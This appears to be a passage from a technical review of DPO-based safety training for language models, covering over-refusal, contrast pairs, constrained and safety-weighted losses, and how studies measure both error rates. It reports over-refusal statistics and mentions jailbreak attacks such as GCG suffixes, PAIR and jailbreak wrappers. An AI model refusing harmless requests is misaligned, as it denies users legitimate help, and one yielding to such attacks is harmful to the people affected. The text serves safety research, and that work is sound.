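*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proves that SFT on a helpful answer can strengthen a model's preference for refusing. Some of the directions in which a helpful example moves the model also make refusals more likely. A small step along those directions shifts the preference towards refusing if it raises the log-probability of a refusal more than that of the helpful answer. The proof depends on that condition, so it doesn't show that every helpful example has this effect.

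In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of prompts that asked for political manipulation. After four epochs, its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks had fallen from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts had risen from 2% to 74%, although few of those prompts concern politics. They used supervised training, not DPO, but their data, like preference pairs that always favor the refusal, had no examples where answering was the right response.

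### Pairs that reject an unnecessary refusal

The remedy in DPO is to add contrast pairs, in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred over an unnecessary refusal. These pairs work best when the harmless prompt is worded much like a harmful one. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built XSB, a test set in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, partly by taking harmless prompts, such as one about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and changing as little as possible to make them harmful. The prompts below are modeled on theirs, and the responses are invented.

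| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I strangle a person? | How do I strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights? |
| Chosen response | "I won't help you hurt someone. If you're afraid of what you might do, please call a crisis line now." | "Unplug them, find the plug end and feed it back through the knots one at a time." |
| Rejected response | "Sure, here's how," followed by instructions | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with strangling." |

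Suppose training raises the log-probability of refusal by 3 relative to the other response on both prompts. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is +0.3 on the harmful request and −0.3 on the harmless one. The losses are 0.554 and 0.854, and their average of 0.704 is slightly above the 0.693 at the start of training. To lower the loss on both pairs, the model has to respond differently to the request about a person and the one about a string of lights.

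The ratio of refusal pairs to contrast pairs also matters. With nine refusal pairs for every contrast pair, the same shift towards refusing would lower the average loss to 0.584. If the model made only this kind of shift, its loss would keep falling until the refusal pairs reached a margin of about 2.2. A small share of contrast pairs therefore slows the drift towards general refusal but does not prevent it. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of request can still reach a lower loss.

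As with refusals, it seems to matter who writes the helpful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues compared helpful answers from an outside source with answers that Qwen3-8B generated itself and a classifier checked. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% with the outside answers to 5.2% with the model's own, while unsafe answers rose modestly. Some of the difference could come from the classifier check, which the outside answers had not gone through.

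### DPO without harmless prompts

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, show how much over-refusal can depend on how developers select preference pairs. Their method, AIDSAFE, uses several language model agents to write reasoning about safety policies before each answer. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on this reasoning with SFT and then applied DPO, using prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset organized by type of harm. They measured over-refusal on XSTest as accuracy, the percentage of harmless prompts that the model does not refuse.

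The first DPO run trained on the best and worst of several responses sampled from the SFT model, as judged by ShieldGemma, a safety classifier. The resulting model reached 100% safety, but its over-refusal accuracy dropped as low as 51.82%, meaning it refused nearly half the harmless prompts. That accuracy had been 98.80% before SFT and 91.84% before DPO.

The pairs contained little contrast because the SFT model's rejected responses followed the safety policies almost as well as its chosen ones. Razin and colleagues had found that pairs of two refusals made models refuse less, but these pairs of two safe responses made the model refuse more. The ranking may explain the difference. Among responses that are all safe, a harm classifier probably gives the best score to the one that says least about the topic, and training on that preference would reward evasive answers. Kumarage and colleagues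 didn't test this explanation.

The second run used worse rejected responses, produced by placing misleading beliefs before the prompt. Another model, called an "ear-whisperer", wrote these beliefs. Over-refusal accuracy was 80.67%. The share of safe responses rose from 85.95% to 94.22% on WildChat, a set of real user prompts, but by only about one point on BeaverTails and under jailbreaks. Using these rejected responses avoided the collapse, but the model still refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before DPO. Neither run included contrast pairs, which are the more direct remedy.

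DPO appears to have reduced over-refusal without them in a study of Hausa, a West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on translated safety data and tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts. After SFT on 3,000 human-corrected examples, the model refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts. DPO cut that to 11.0%, while the reported refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 100%. With 7,000 machine-translated examples added, DPO cut false refusals from 24.5% to 11.0%.

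These results are much weaker than they look. The untuned model already had a false refusal rate of 9.6% and a refusal rate of 100% on harmful prompts, because the judge counted any reply it considered safe as a refusal. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, the model trained with DPO produced garbled sentences about the shop's history, which neither refused the request nor helped with it. Lemofouet and colleagues scored the language quality of replies to harmful prompts from 0 to 1. SFT on the smaller dataset raised the score from 0.021 to 0.238, and DPO then lowered it to 0.023. Helpfulness on harmless prompts also returned almost exactly to its original level. DPO seems to have undone most of what the model learned from SFT, including its tendency to refuse.

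Even the 11.0% false refusal rate is doubtful. The judge labeled each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and the helpfulness score counts a partly helpful answer as half. If the model refused only 11% of the prompts, the other 89% would give a score of at least 0.445, but the reported score is 0.255. Either the reported refusal rate is too low or the helpfulness score is calculated differently.

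### DPO with harmless prompts

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, provide the best evidence on contrast pairs, mainly from Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. They turned harmful prompts into templates by putting slots in place of the phrases that made them harmful. Filling a slot with a dangerous substance gives a harmful prompt, and filling it with a kitchen ingredient gives a harmless counterpart. They then translated the templates into dozens of languages.

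After SFT on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, the researchers sampled the model's responses to build on-policy pairs. They used a harmful prompt only if the model had both refused and complied across three attempts. For harmless prompts, they paired a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal. If the model hadn't refused a harmless prompt on its own, they used a system prompt to make it refuse. Bilibili used a system prompt for the opposite purpose, to obtain good refusals.

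Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, 53,184 were contrast pairs. Few harmful prompts yielded a pair because the model almost never complied with them after SFT. Nearly 15,000 of the contrast pairs used short, ordinary task requests. Without these, short requests in the safety data would almost always have come with a refusal, and the model could have learned to refuse short requests in general.

The table shows the results after each stage for three models. The first two columns are averages over many languages on prompts derived from HarmBench.

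| Model and stage | ASR on harmful prompts (%) | Over-refusal on harmless twins (%) | Over-refusal on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, as released | 10.3 | 10.3 | 82.6 |
| Apertus-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| Apertus-8B after SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 34.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, as released | 21.5 | 2.7 | 52.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B after SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B after SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 49.8 |
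| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 15.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 24.8 |

SFT made all three models safer but more likely to refuse the harmless twins. DPO then reduced those refusals in every model while the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low. For Apertus, both rates ended below those of the released model. Encouragingly, DPO didn't bring back harmful answers, even though nine out of ten of its training pairs rewarded answering.

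On OR-Bench, over-refusal by Apertus and Olmo fell after SFT and rose after DPO, the opposite of the pattern on the twins. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts were harmful, so some of the added refusals may be correct. These mislabeled prompts could account for all of Apertus's 7-point increase, but not all of Olmo's 23-point increase. Human raters also agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked on the twins. They often disagreed because a softened prompt still seemed harmful, so the rates in the middle column are probably too high.

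The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the contrast pairs, because it had no DPO run without them and the loss included an extra SFT term on the chosen response. The pairs don't always help, either. When the researchers trained the base version of Apertus on only the safety data, without general instructions, over-refusal on the twins was 12.5% after SFT and 12.2% after DPO.

### How much safety the correction costs

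Teaching a model to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones usually makes it answer some harmful ones too. López-Ávila and colleagues measured this tradeoff. They wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers factual questions about the same election. They used their own method, boundary-aware self-distillation, rather than DPO. It trains the model to imitate refusals of harmful prompts and, on harmless prompts, penalizes it for moving away from its original predictions.

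One study compared training with and without about 5,000 harmless prompts, each adapted from a harmful prompt on the same topic. The test used 1,539 harmful and 1,539 harmless prompts held out of training. Adding the harmless prompts to training cut the refusal rate on harmless test prompts from 0.329 to 0.042. The refusal rate on harmful test prompts also fell, from 0.919 to 0.877.

The model refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and 64 fewer harmful ones, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but that raised the share it didn't refuse by about half, from 8.1% to 12.3%.

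Whether that is a good trade depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm each error does. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the boundary data would be worth using as long as one missed refusal did less harm than seven unnecessary ones. With ten harmless requests for every harmful one, the threshold would be about seventy unnecessary refusals. A developer might accept this trade for political persuasion but not for weapons.

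The rate comes from one model and one topic, and the researchers hadn't fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts. DPO could give a different rate, because a contrast pair lowers the probability of an unnecessary refusal, whereas their penalty only discourages change. Builders can measure their own rate by training with and without the contrast pairs and testing on matched prompts. Trying to remove over-refusal in a later round of training can also make the model less safe.

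### Reporting the two rates together

A low ASR may only show that a model refuses everything, and it can also hide large differences in how often models refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B on the translated HarmBench prompts, and each had an ASR of 0.4%. But GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless twins, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%.

A report on safety training should give the refusal rates on harmful prompts and on matched harmless ones, for the original model and after each training stage. Subtracting the second rate from the first conveniently summarizes both in one number, because a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score zero. In the boundary experiment, the difference rose from 0.59 to 0.84. But this difference treats answering a harmful prompt and refusing a harmless one as equally bad, so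 readers who weigh these errors differently need both rates.

ASR should be reported alongside these rates because it can't be calculated from them. The Hausa results show why someone also has to read a sample of the replies. A second over-refusal benchmark is also worth running, because OR-Bench and the harmless twins gave sharply different results for Apertus and Olmo.

Studies that measure refusals should say what counts as one, because the definition can change the conclusion. Yuan and colleagues labeled responses by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, where a partial refusal might decline at first and then answer. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal that SFT had introduced disappeared, which means the models had mainly become more hesitant.

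Tests that use single questions may also understate how often a model refuses harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a fantasy game or an ethics class, each with 20 prompts that were harmless in that context. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time in these conversations. It refused about 27% of harmless single prompts according to the breakdown by prompt type, although the paper's text gives 57%. A product built for long conversations needs this kind of test, because a model that recognizes harmless single questions can still ignore the context that makes other questions harmless.

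Jailbreak tests need a harmless control too. Neuwinger and colleagues put both harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak wrappers, which are text meant to get past a model's refusals. For the released Apertus-8B-Instruct, SFT cut the attack success rate on wrapped harmful requests from 31.8% to 0.9%, but refusals of wrapped harmless requests rose from 5.3% to 20.5%. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from refusing the wrapper regardless of the request inside. After DPO, the attack success rate fell to 0.2% and refusals of wrapped harmless requests fell to 8.5%.

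## Choosing a loss that balances safety and helpfulness

Contrast pairs balance safety and helpfulness through the training data. The loss also affects this balance, because it determines how strongly each pair influences the model and when that influence weakens. Some developers use an ordinary preference loss on safety data. Others use a loss that treats helpfulness and harm as separate quantities, which usually requires a separate label for each.

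### Ordinary preference losses on safety data

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, compared 11 preference losses on the same data. They trained Falcon 11B Instruct, a chat model, on 47,077 response pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using the safer response in each pair as the chosen one. They tested the models on ALERT, a benchmark with about 14,000 plain harmful prompts and 31,000 prompts that contain a ready-made attack, such as a misleading suffix. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the responses.

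The table shows five of the models. Its last column averages the six general benchmarks in the paper.

| Loss | Safe responses to plain prompts (%) | ASR on attack prompts (%) | Instruction following | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.42 | 45.60 | 0.387 | 0.298 |
| DPO | 99.30 | 1.04 | 0.373 | 0.293 |
| Robust DPO | 99.86 | 0.06 | 0.387 | 0.299 |
| IPO | 99.87 | 0.07 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
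| NCA | 97.97 | 3.47 | 0.371 | 0.302 |

Standard DPO cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 46% to 1%. Two variants cut it further. Robust DPO allows for a share of wrong labels, and identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a fixed target for the gap between the two responses and penalizes the squared distance from it. But ORPO, which has no reference model, left the ASR at 33%.

Alami and colleagues report a decline in general ability, particularly in mathematics, but the evidence is weak. With DPO, the mathematics score fell from 0.012 to 0.004, but the original model solved only about 1% of the problems to begin with. The general average barely changed except with IPO, which cut the instruction-following score by more than a quarter. They recommend noise contrastive alignment (NCA), whose loss has separate terms for each response as well as for the contrast between them. On these figures,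 robust DPO looks at least as good, since it had a far lower ASR and the same instruction-following score as the original model.

A bigger problem is that the comparison includes no over-refusal test. The general benchmarks can't replace one because their questions rarely resemble harmful requests. The Falcon results show that ordinary losses can make a model safe on these prompts, but not how many harmless requests it now refuses.

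### Putting a price on harm

A single preference label can't record that one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and one response gives working instructions while the other declines. A rater who judges only helpfulness will prefer the instructions, and DPO on that label trains the model to give them.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed the helpfulness and harmfulness of Llama-2-7B. Average helpfulness rose from 1.78 to 6.16 on a reward model's scale, but average harm also rose, from 10.63 to 12.45 on the scale of a cost model, which scores unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.

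Researchers who want to control both quantities usually start from a constrained problem, which is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm under a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le C_{\max}$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $c$ is the cost, and $C_{\max}$ is the cost limit. The KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the reference model's. The first part is the standard RLHF objective. Safe RLHF (2023) solves this problem with PPO, a reward model and a cost model.

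The standard way to handle the limit is to replace it with a penalty. A multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ combines the two scores into one, $r-\lambda c$. Suppose the instructions for reading the messages have a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, while the refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3. At $\lambda=0$, the instructions score higher, 5 to 2. At $\lambda=0.4$, their lead shrinks to 3.4 against 3.2. At $\lambda=1$, the refusal scores higher, 5 to 1. The right $\lambda$ is the smallest one that keeps average harm within the limit.

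#### Constrained DPO

Constrained DPO, proposed by Liu, Zheng and Sun, searches for that value of $\lambda$ by alternating between two steps. It needs a reward model and a cost model first. In the first step, the trainer fixes $\lambda$, scores both responses in every pair with $r-\lambda c$, and randomly picks one to label as chosen. The probability of picking the higher-scoring response is $\sigma$ of the difference in scores, so the refusal above would be chosen 98% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 45% at $\lambda=0.4$. The trainer then runs ordinary DPO on the relabeled pairs.

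In the second step, the trainer estimates the average cost of the new model's responses and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-C_{\max})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the model is too harmful on average, $\lambda$ goes up and the next round of relabeling favors safer responses. If it is well within the limit, $\lambda$ comes down.

Liu, Zheng and Sun tested the models on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, with five responses to each and a harm limit of zero. The Beaver-v1 model in the table was trained with Safe RLHF.

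| Model | Average helpfulness | Average harm, with spread |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

At $\lambda=0.4$, the model stayed within the limit and was much more helpful than Beaver-v1. But its average harm score of −0.58 is very small compared with the spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the responses were on the unsafe side of zero. The same estimate for $\lambda=1$ is about 22%. A model can therefore meet the limit and still respond unsafely to nearly half of the test prompts, because very safe responses offset the unsafe ones in the average.

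The paper describes this as a safety guarantee that DPO lacks. The guarantee holds only if the cost model is accurate, there are enough relabeled data to recover $r-\lambda c$, and DPO finds the best possible model for those data. Even then, it limits only average harm, so it does not bound the harm an attacker can cause. For example, a model whose responses have a cost of −1 on 999 ordinary prompts and 500 on a single jailbreak has an average cost of about −0.5. It satisfies the constraint, but an attacker will send only the jailbreak.

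#### Training for one goal and then the other

SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization), which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids combining the scores. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as aligning a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. The formula for the best model at a given price shows why this can work:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{the best helpful model}}\;\times\;e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}$$

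The first part is the target of DPO on helpfulness labels. Multiplying by the last factor amounts to a second round of DPO on safety labels, with the helpful model as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the second round would use 0.25. A larger $\lambda$ makes $\beta/\lambda$ smaller, which lets the model move further from its helpful starting point.

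Each round needs only one kind of label, so the helpfulness pairs and the safety pairs can come from different datasets. The safety weight $\lambda$ stays fixed during the second round, so changing the balance means repeating that round. The derivation also assumes that the first round reaches its ideal solution. Real training stops short of it, and the second round can erase some of the helpfulness from the first. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, SACPO made two small models safer but less helpful than SFT did.

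### Using yes-or-no safety labels

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, needs neither a cost model nor a second round. It uses labels that record only whether each response is unsafe. The method first edits the dataset, as the table shows.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps it |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps it and adds Δ |
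| Unsafe | Safe | Flips it, so that the safe response becomes the chosen one, and adds Δ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops it |

After this step, the chosen response is always safe. The loss is the DPO loss with one extra term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-(s_l-s_w)\,\Delta\big)$$

The label $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and $m$ is the usual margin. If both responses are safe, the extra term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If only one is safe, the term equals a positive constant $\Delta$, which the loss subtracts from the margin.

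Ordinary DPO gives the earlier pair, which has a margin of 0.6, a gradient weight of 0.35. With $\Delta=2$, the weight becomes $\sigma(2-0.6)$, about 0.80, and falls back to 0.35 only when the margin reaches 2.6. Training therefore keeps widening the margin for much longer on mixed pairs than on pairs where both responses are safe.

Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO) also works in one stage, by folding the helpfulness and safety labels into a single supervised loss.

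#### Where the extra term comes from

Nguyen and colleagues object that SafeDPO's $\Delta$ is a heuristic, because Kim and colleagues added it to the loss without deriving it from the objective. Nguyen and colleagues derive it by subtracting a fixed penalty $C$ from the helpfulness reward of any unsafe response and then following the usual derivation of the DPO loss. The penalty ends up inside the sigmoid, where SafeDPO has $\Delta$.

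If 30% of raters find a refusal more helpful than the harmful answer, ordinary DPO on their labels moves the refusal's margin towards $\log(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85, so the model learns to favor the harmful answer. Adding a penalty of 2 raises the target to 1.15, and the model learns to favor the refusal. The penalty has to exceed the harmful answer's helpfulness advantage, here 0.85, and a developer could in principle set it on that basis.

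However, the derivation assumes that the pairs keep their original order. After SafeDPO flips the conflicting pairs, the refusal is always the preferred response, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\Delta$. The constant then affects how strongly training widens the margin but no longer sets a target for it. Nguyen and colleagues also flip and drop pairs in their experiments, because a very large penalty makes training unstable. Their proof that training recovers the best safe model therefore doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

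Their method, Bregman safety optimization (BSO), turns the SafeDPO loss into a family of losses, each using a different Bregman divergence to measure the distance between the model's preference for one response over the other and the preference it should have. The losses all have the same ideal solution, but they weight pairs differently during training. In SafeDPO, no pair's weight can exceed 1. The researchers' preferred version of BSO has no such limit, and it gives the worked pair with a penalty of 2 a weight of 1.53.

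With the penalty of 30 from the main experiments, the same formula gives a new mixed pair a weight of around $10^{15}$. The training code caps the size of each gradient, which keeps this weight from ruining the model, but the pair would still dominate any batch it appears in. That may be why the method is sensitive to its settings. Raising the exponent that controls the growth of the weights from 0.2 to 0.6 made both safety and helpfulness collapse, and on the smaller model safety fell again at penalties of 40 and above.

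Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses, as measured by a reward model and a cost model. DeepSeek-V4 gave the same ranking for Llama 3.2 3B. Both trained models are very small, and the paper has no jailbreak tests.

SafeDPO and BSO have a stricter goal than Constrained DPO. As the penalty grows without limit, the ideal model gives no unsafe responses, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. But this result, too, applies only to prompts like those in the training data. It also assumes correct labels, a model flexible enough to fit any preference, and data that cover every possible pair of responses. A jailbreak prompt may look nothing like the training prompts, and the training pairs contain only a tiny share of the responses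 a model could write.

### Holding back the push on each pair

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, object that the model's probabilities enter the DPO, IPO and SafeDPO losses only through the difference $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. This allows the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. The losses also don't account for how probable the two responses were to begin with.

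Their own loss, Suan, has two parts:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

The first part compares the two responses directly, without the reference model. If the refusal has a log-probability of −10 and the harmful answer −20, the refusal is already far more likely, and with $\tau=1$ the pair's weight is $\sigma(-11)$, or about 0.00002. DPO would start the same pair at 0.5. The constant $\tau$ lets training stop sooner, which is the opposite of what SafeDPO's $\Delta$ does. The second part penalizes any movement of either response away from its reference probability, and limits how strong the pull back toward it can become.

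This design should reduce over-refusal, since it leaves alone the pairs that the model already orders correctly. It could also leave some harmful behavior in place. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long harmful answer has a very low log-probability even if the model would readily write it. For example, a short refusal might have a log-probability of −10 and a long harmful answer −100, and Suan would leave that pair alone even though the model starts to comply almost every time.

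Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on general instructions and then with each loss on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table averages their results over the eight models. A judge model scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Training | HarmBench ASR (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | Over-refusal on OR-Bench (%) | Answer quality on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
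| SFT | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.37 |

The paper claims superior safety alignment for Suan, but Suan's ASR was higher than DPO's in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark. On average, Suan cut over-refusal on OR-Bench by about 28 percentage points compared with DPO, but raised the HarmBench ASR by about 7 percentage points, more than doubling it. That may well be a good tradeoff for a general assistant. The prompts were plain harmful requests, and the researchers leave jailbreaks to future work.

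#### Balancing the two responses in a pair

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to a different imbalance. For each response, they measure how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the response. They call this mutual information and treat it as a sign of how well the model comprehends the response. In safety data, the two responses in a pair often differ widely on this measure, and for unsafe prompts the safe response usually scores higher.

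To test whether the gap in mutual information matters, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, split them at the median gap, and ran DPO on each half. The half with large gaps produced larger margins during training but less safe models. They call this overfitting because the model fits the individual responses without learning the preference between them. The differences were modest. For Mistral-7B, the model trained on small gaps did better by 1.28 points on StrongREJECT and by 4 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest. The two halves could also differ in other ways, such as response length. Still, the result matches *More is Less*, in which Wang and colleagues found that models learned the least about safety from the pairs that were easiest to fit.

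Balanced DPO multiplies the two halves of the DPO margin by separate weights:

$$a_w=\frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}},\qquad a_l=\frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}$$

$I_w$ and $I_l$ are the mutual information of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ is 1.5. If the chosen response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the chosen response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48. A scaling factor then keeps the overall size of each update the same as in DPO. The weights apply to whole responses, while some other losses weight parts of a response.

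The weighting could encourage likelihood displacement. The safe response usually has the higher score on unsafe prompts, so training will often push the harmful answer down almost three times as hard as it pushes the refusal up. The paper doesn't report how the probability of the chosen responses changed.

The results were still good. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to plain StrongREJECT questions and to prompts with suffixes from GCG, an attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. The suffixes were not tailored to the models under test.

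| Model and test | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, plain | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, GCG | 97.4 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B, plain | 47.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 77.0 | 65.3 | 46.7 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, plain | 67.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 75.4 | 90.5 | 79.2 | 90.9 |

Balanced DPO was the safest method in every row, although its lead over the next best method ranged from less than a point to 5.5 points in all but one row. It also led on PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, but by only one or two of the 50 requests. Measuring mutual information added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour training run. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, so their results, like those for Falcon, don't measure over-refusal.

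The SafeDPO results for Mistral show that a safety constraint on ordinary prompts can give little protection under attack. Training raised the share of safe responses to plain questions by 25 points but lowered it by 30 points under GCG. The GCG test used only 25 requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a builder who tested only plain questions would have missed it.

### Comparing losses fairly

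All three of the 2026 papers use SafeDPO as a baseline, but they report very different results. Zhao and colleagues found that it left general ability almost intact. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, for instance, was 71.2% before training and 71.5% after. Nguyen and colleagues found it safe but somewhat less helpful. In the *Suan* experiments, it seriously damaged some models. Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 64.3% to 33.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen3-8B's score fell by less than a point.

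The loss can't be the only cause of the damage, because it behaves so differently across studies. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small adapters on compressed copies of base models, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. Zhao and colleagues started from finished chat models and used rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Adapters normally need higher rates, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but the baselines in the *Suan* study used the default settings from their original papers. Those settings may have suited some of the eight models badly. A damaged model can also achieve a low ASR more easily, because a garbled reply is rarely harmful.

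The new methods had an advantage in tuning as well. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose $\tau$ using three of the benchmarks they report results on. Zhao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by StrongREJECT score, and Nguyen and colleagues chose their penalty with the same data and scoring models as in their main comparison. Each paper ranks its own method first. A fairer comparison would tune every loss with the same effort on one set of prompts and report results on another.

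Until such a comparison exists, standard DPO is a reasonable starting point, and $\beta$ is worth tuning before changing the form of the loss. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO's answers degenerated at 0.01, and they cite earlier work that found the best results near 0.1. If the data have separate labels for helpfulness and safety, flipping the pairs whose preferred response is unsafe and dropping those with two unsafe responses takes almost no extra effort and works with any of these losses. A builder who still sees too many unnecessary refusals can then try contrast pairs and a gentler loss such as Suan separately, measuring ASR and over-refusal for each to see which reduces safety less on their model.

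## What DPO changes inside the model

Attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal describe what a model writes, so they can't show whether it has lost the ability to produce harmful text or only stopped using it. The most detailed evidence on this question comes from studies of toxic language, where researchers can find individual components of the model that promote particular words.

### How a layer writes to the output

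A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token it processes. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds something to it, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the stream after the last layer. The hidden vector $h$ in the explanation of likelihood displacement was this final stream.

Each layer makes two additions. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's stream at a time. The MLP's addition is a sum:

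$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i g(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the stream entering the MLP, and $i$ indexes the neurons, each with a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The inner product $k_i\cdot x$ is large when the stream points the same way as the key. The function $g$ turns that product into the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the value vector the layer adds to the stream. GPT-2-medium, the small model in the first experiments, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total.

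In GPT-2, $g$ is GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. Slightly negative inputs give slightly negative outputs, so a neuron that seems to be switched off can still subtract a little of its value vector.

A value vector makes a word more likely if it points the same way as that word's vector in the vocabulary. The prompt affects how strongly a neuron fires but not which words its value vector promotes, so researchers can list those words for each neuron. Training can therefore suppress a word by changing the value vectors that promote it, or by leaving those vectors unchanged and changing which neurons fire.

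### Toxic vectors that DPO leaves in place

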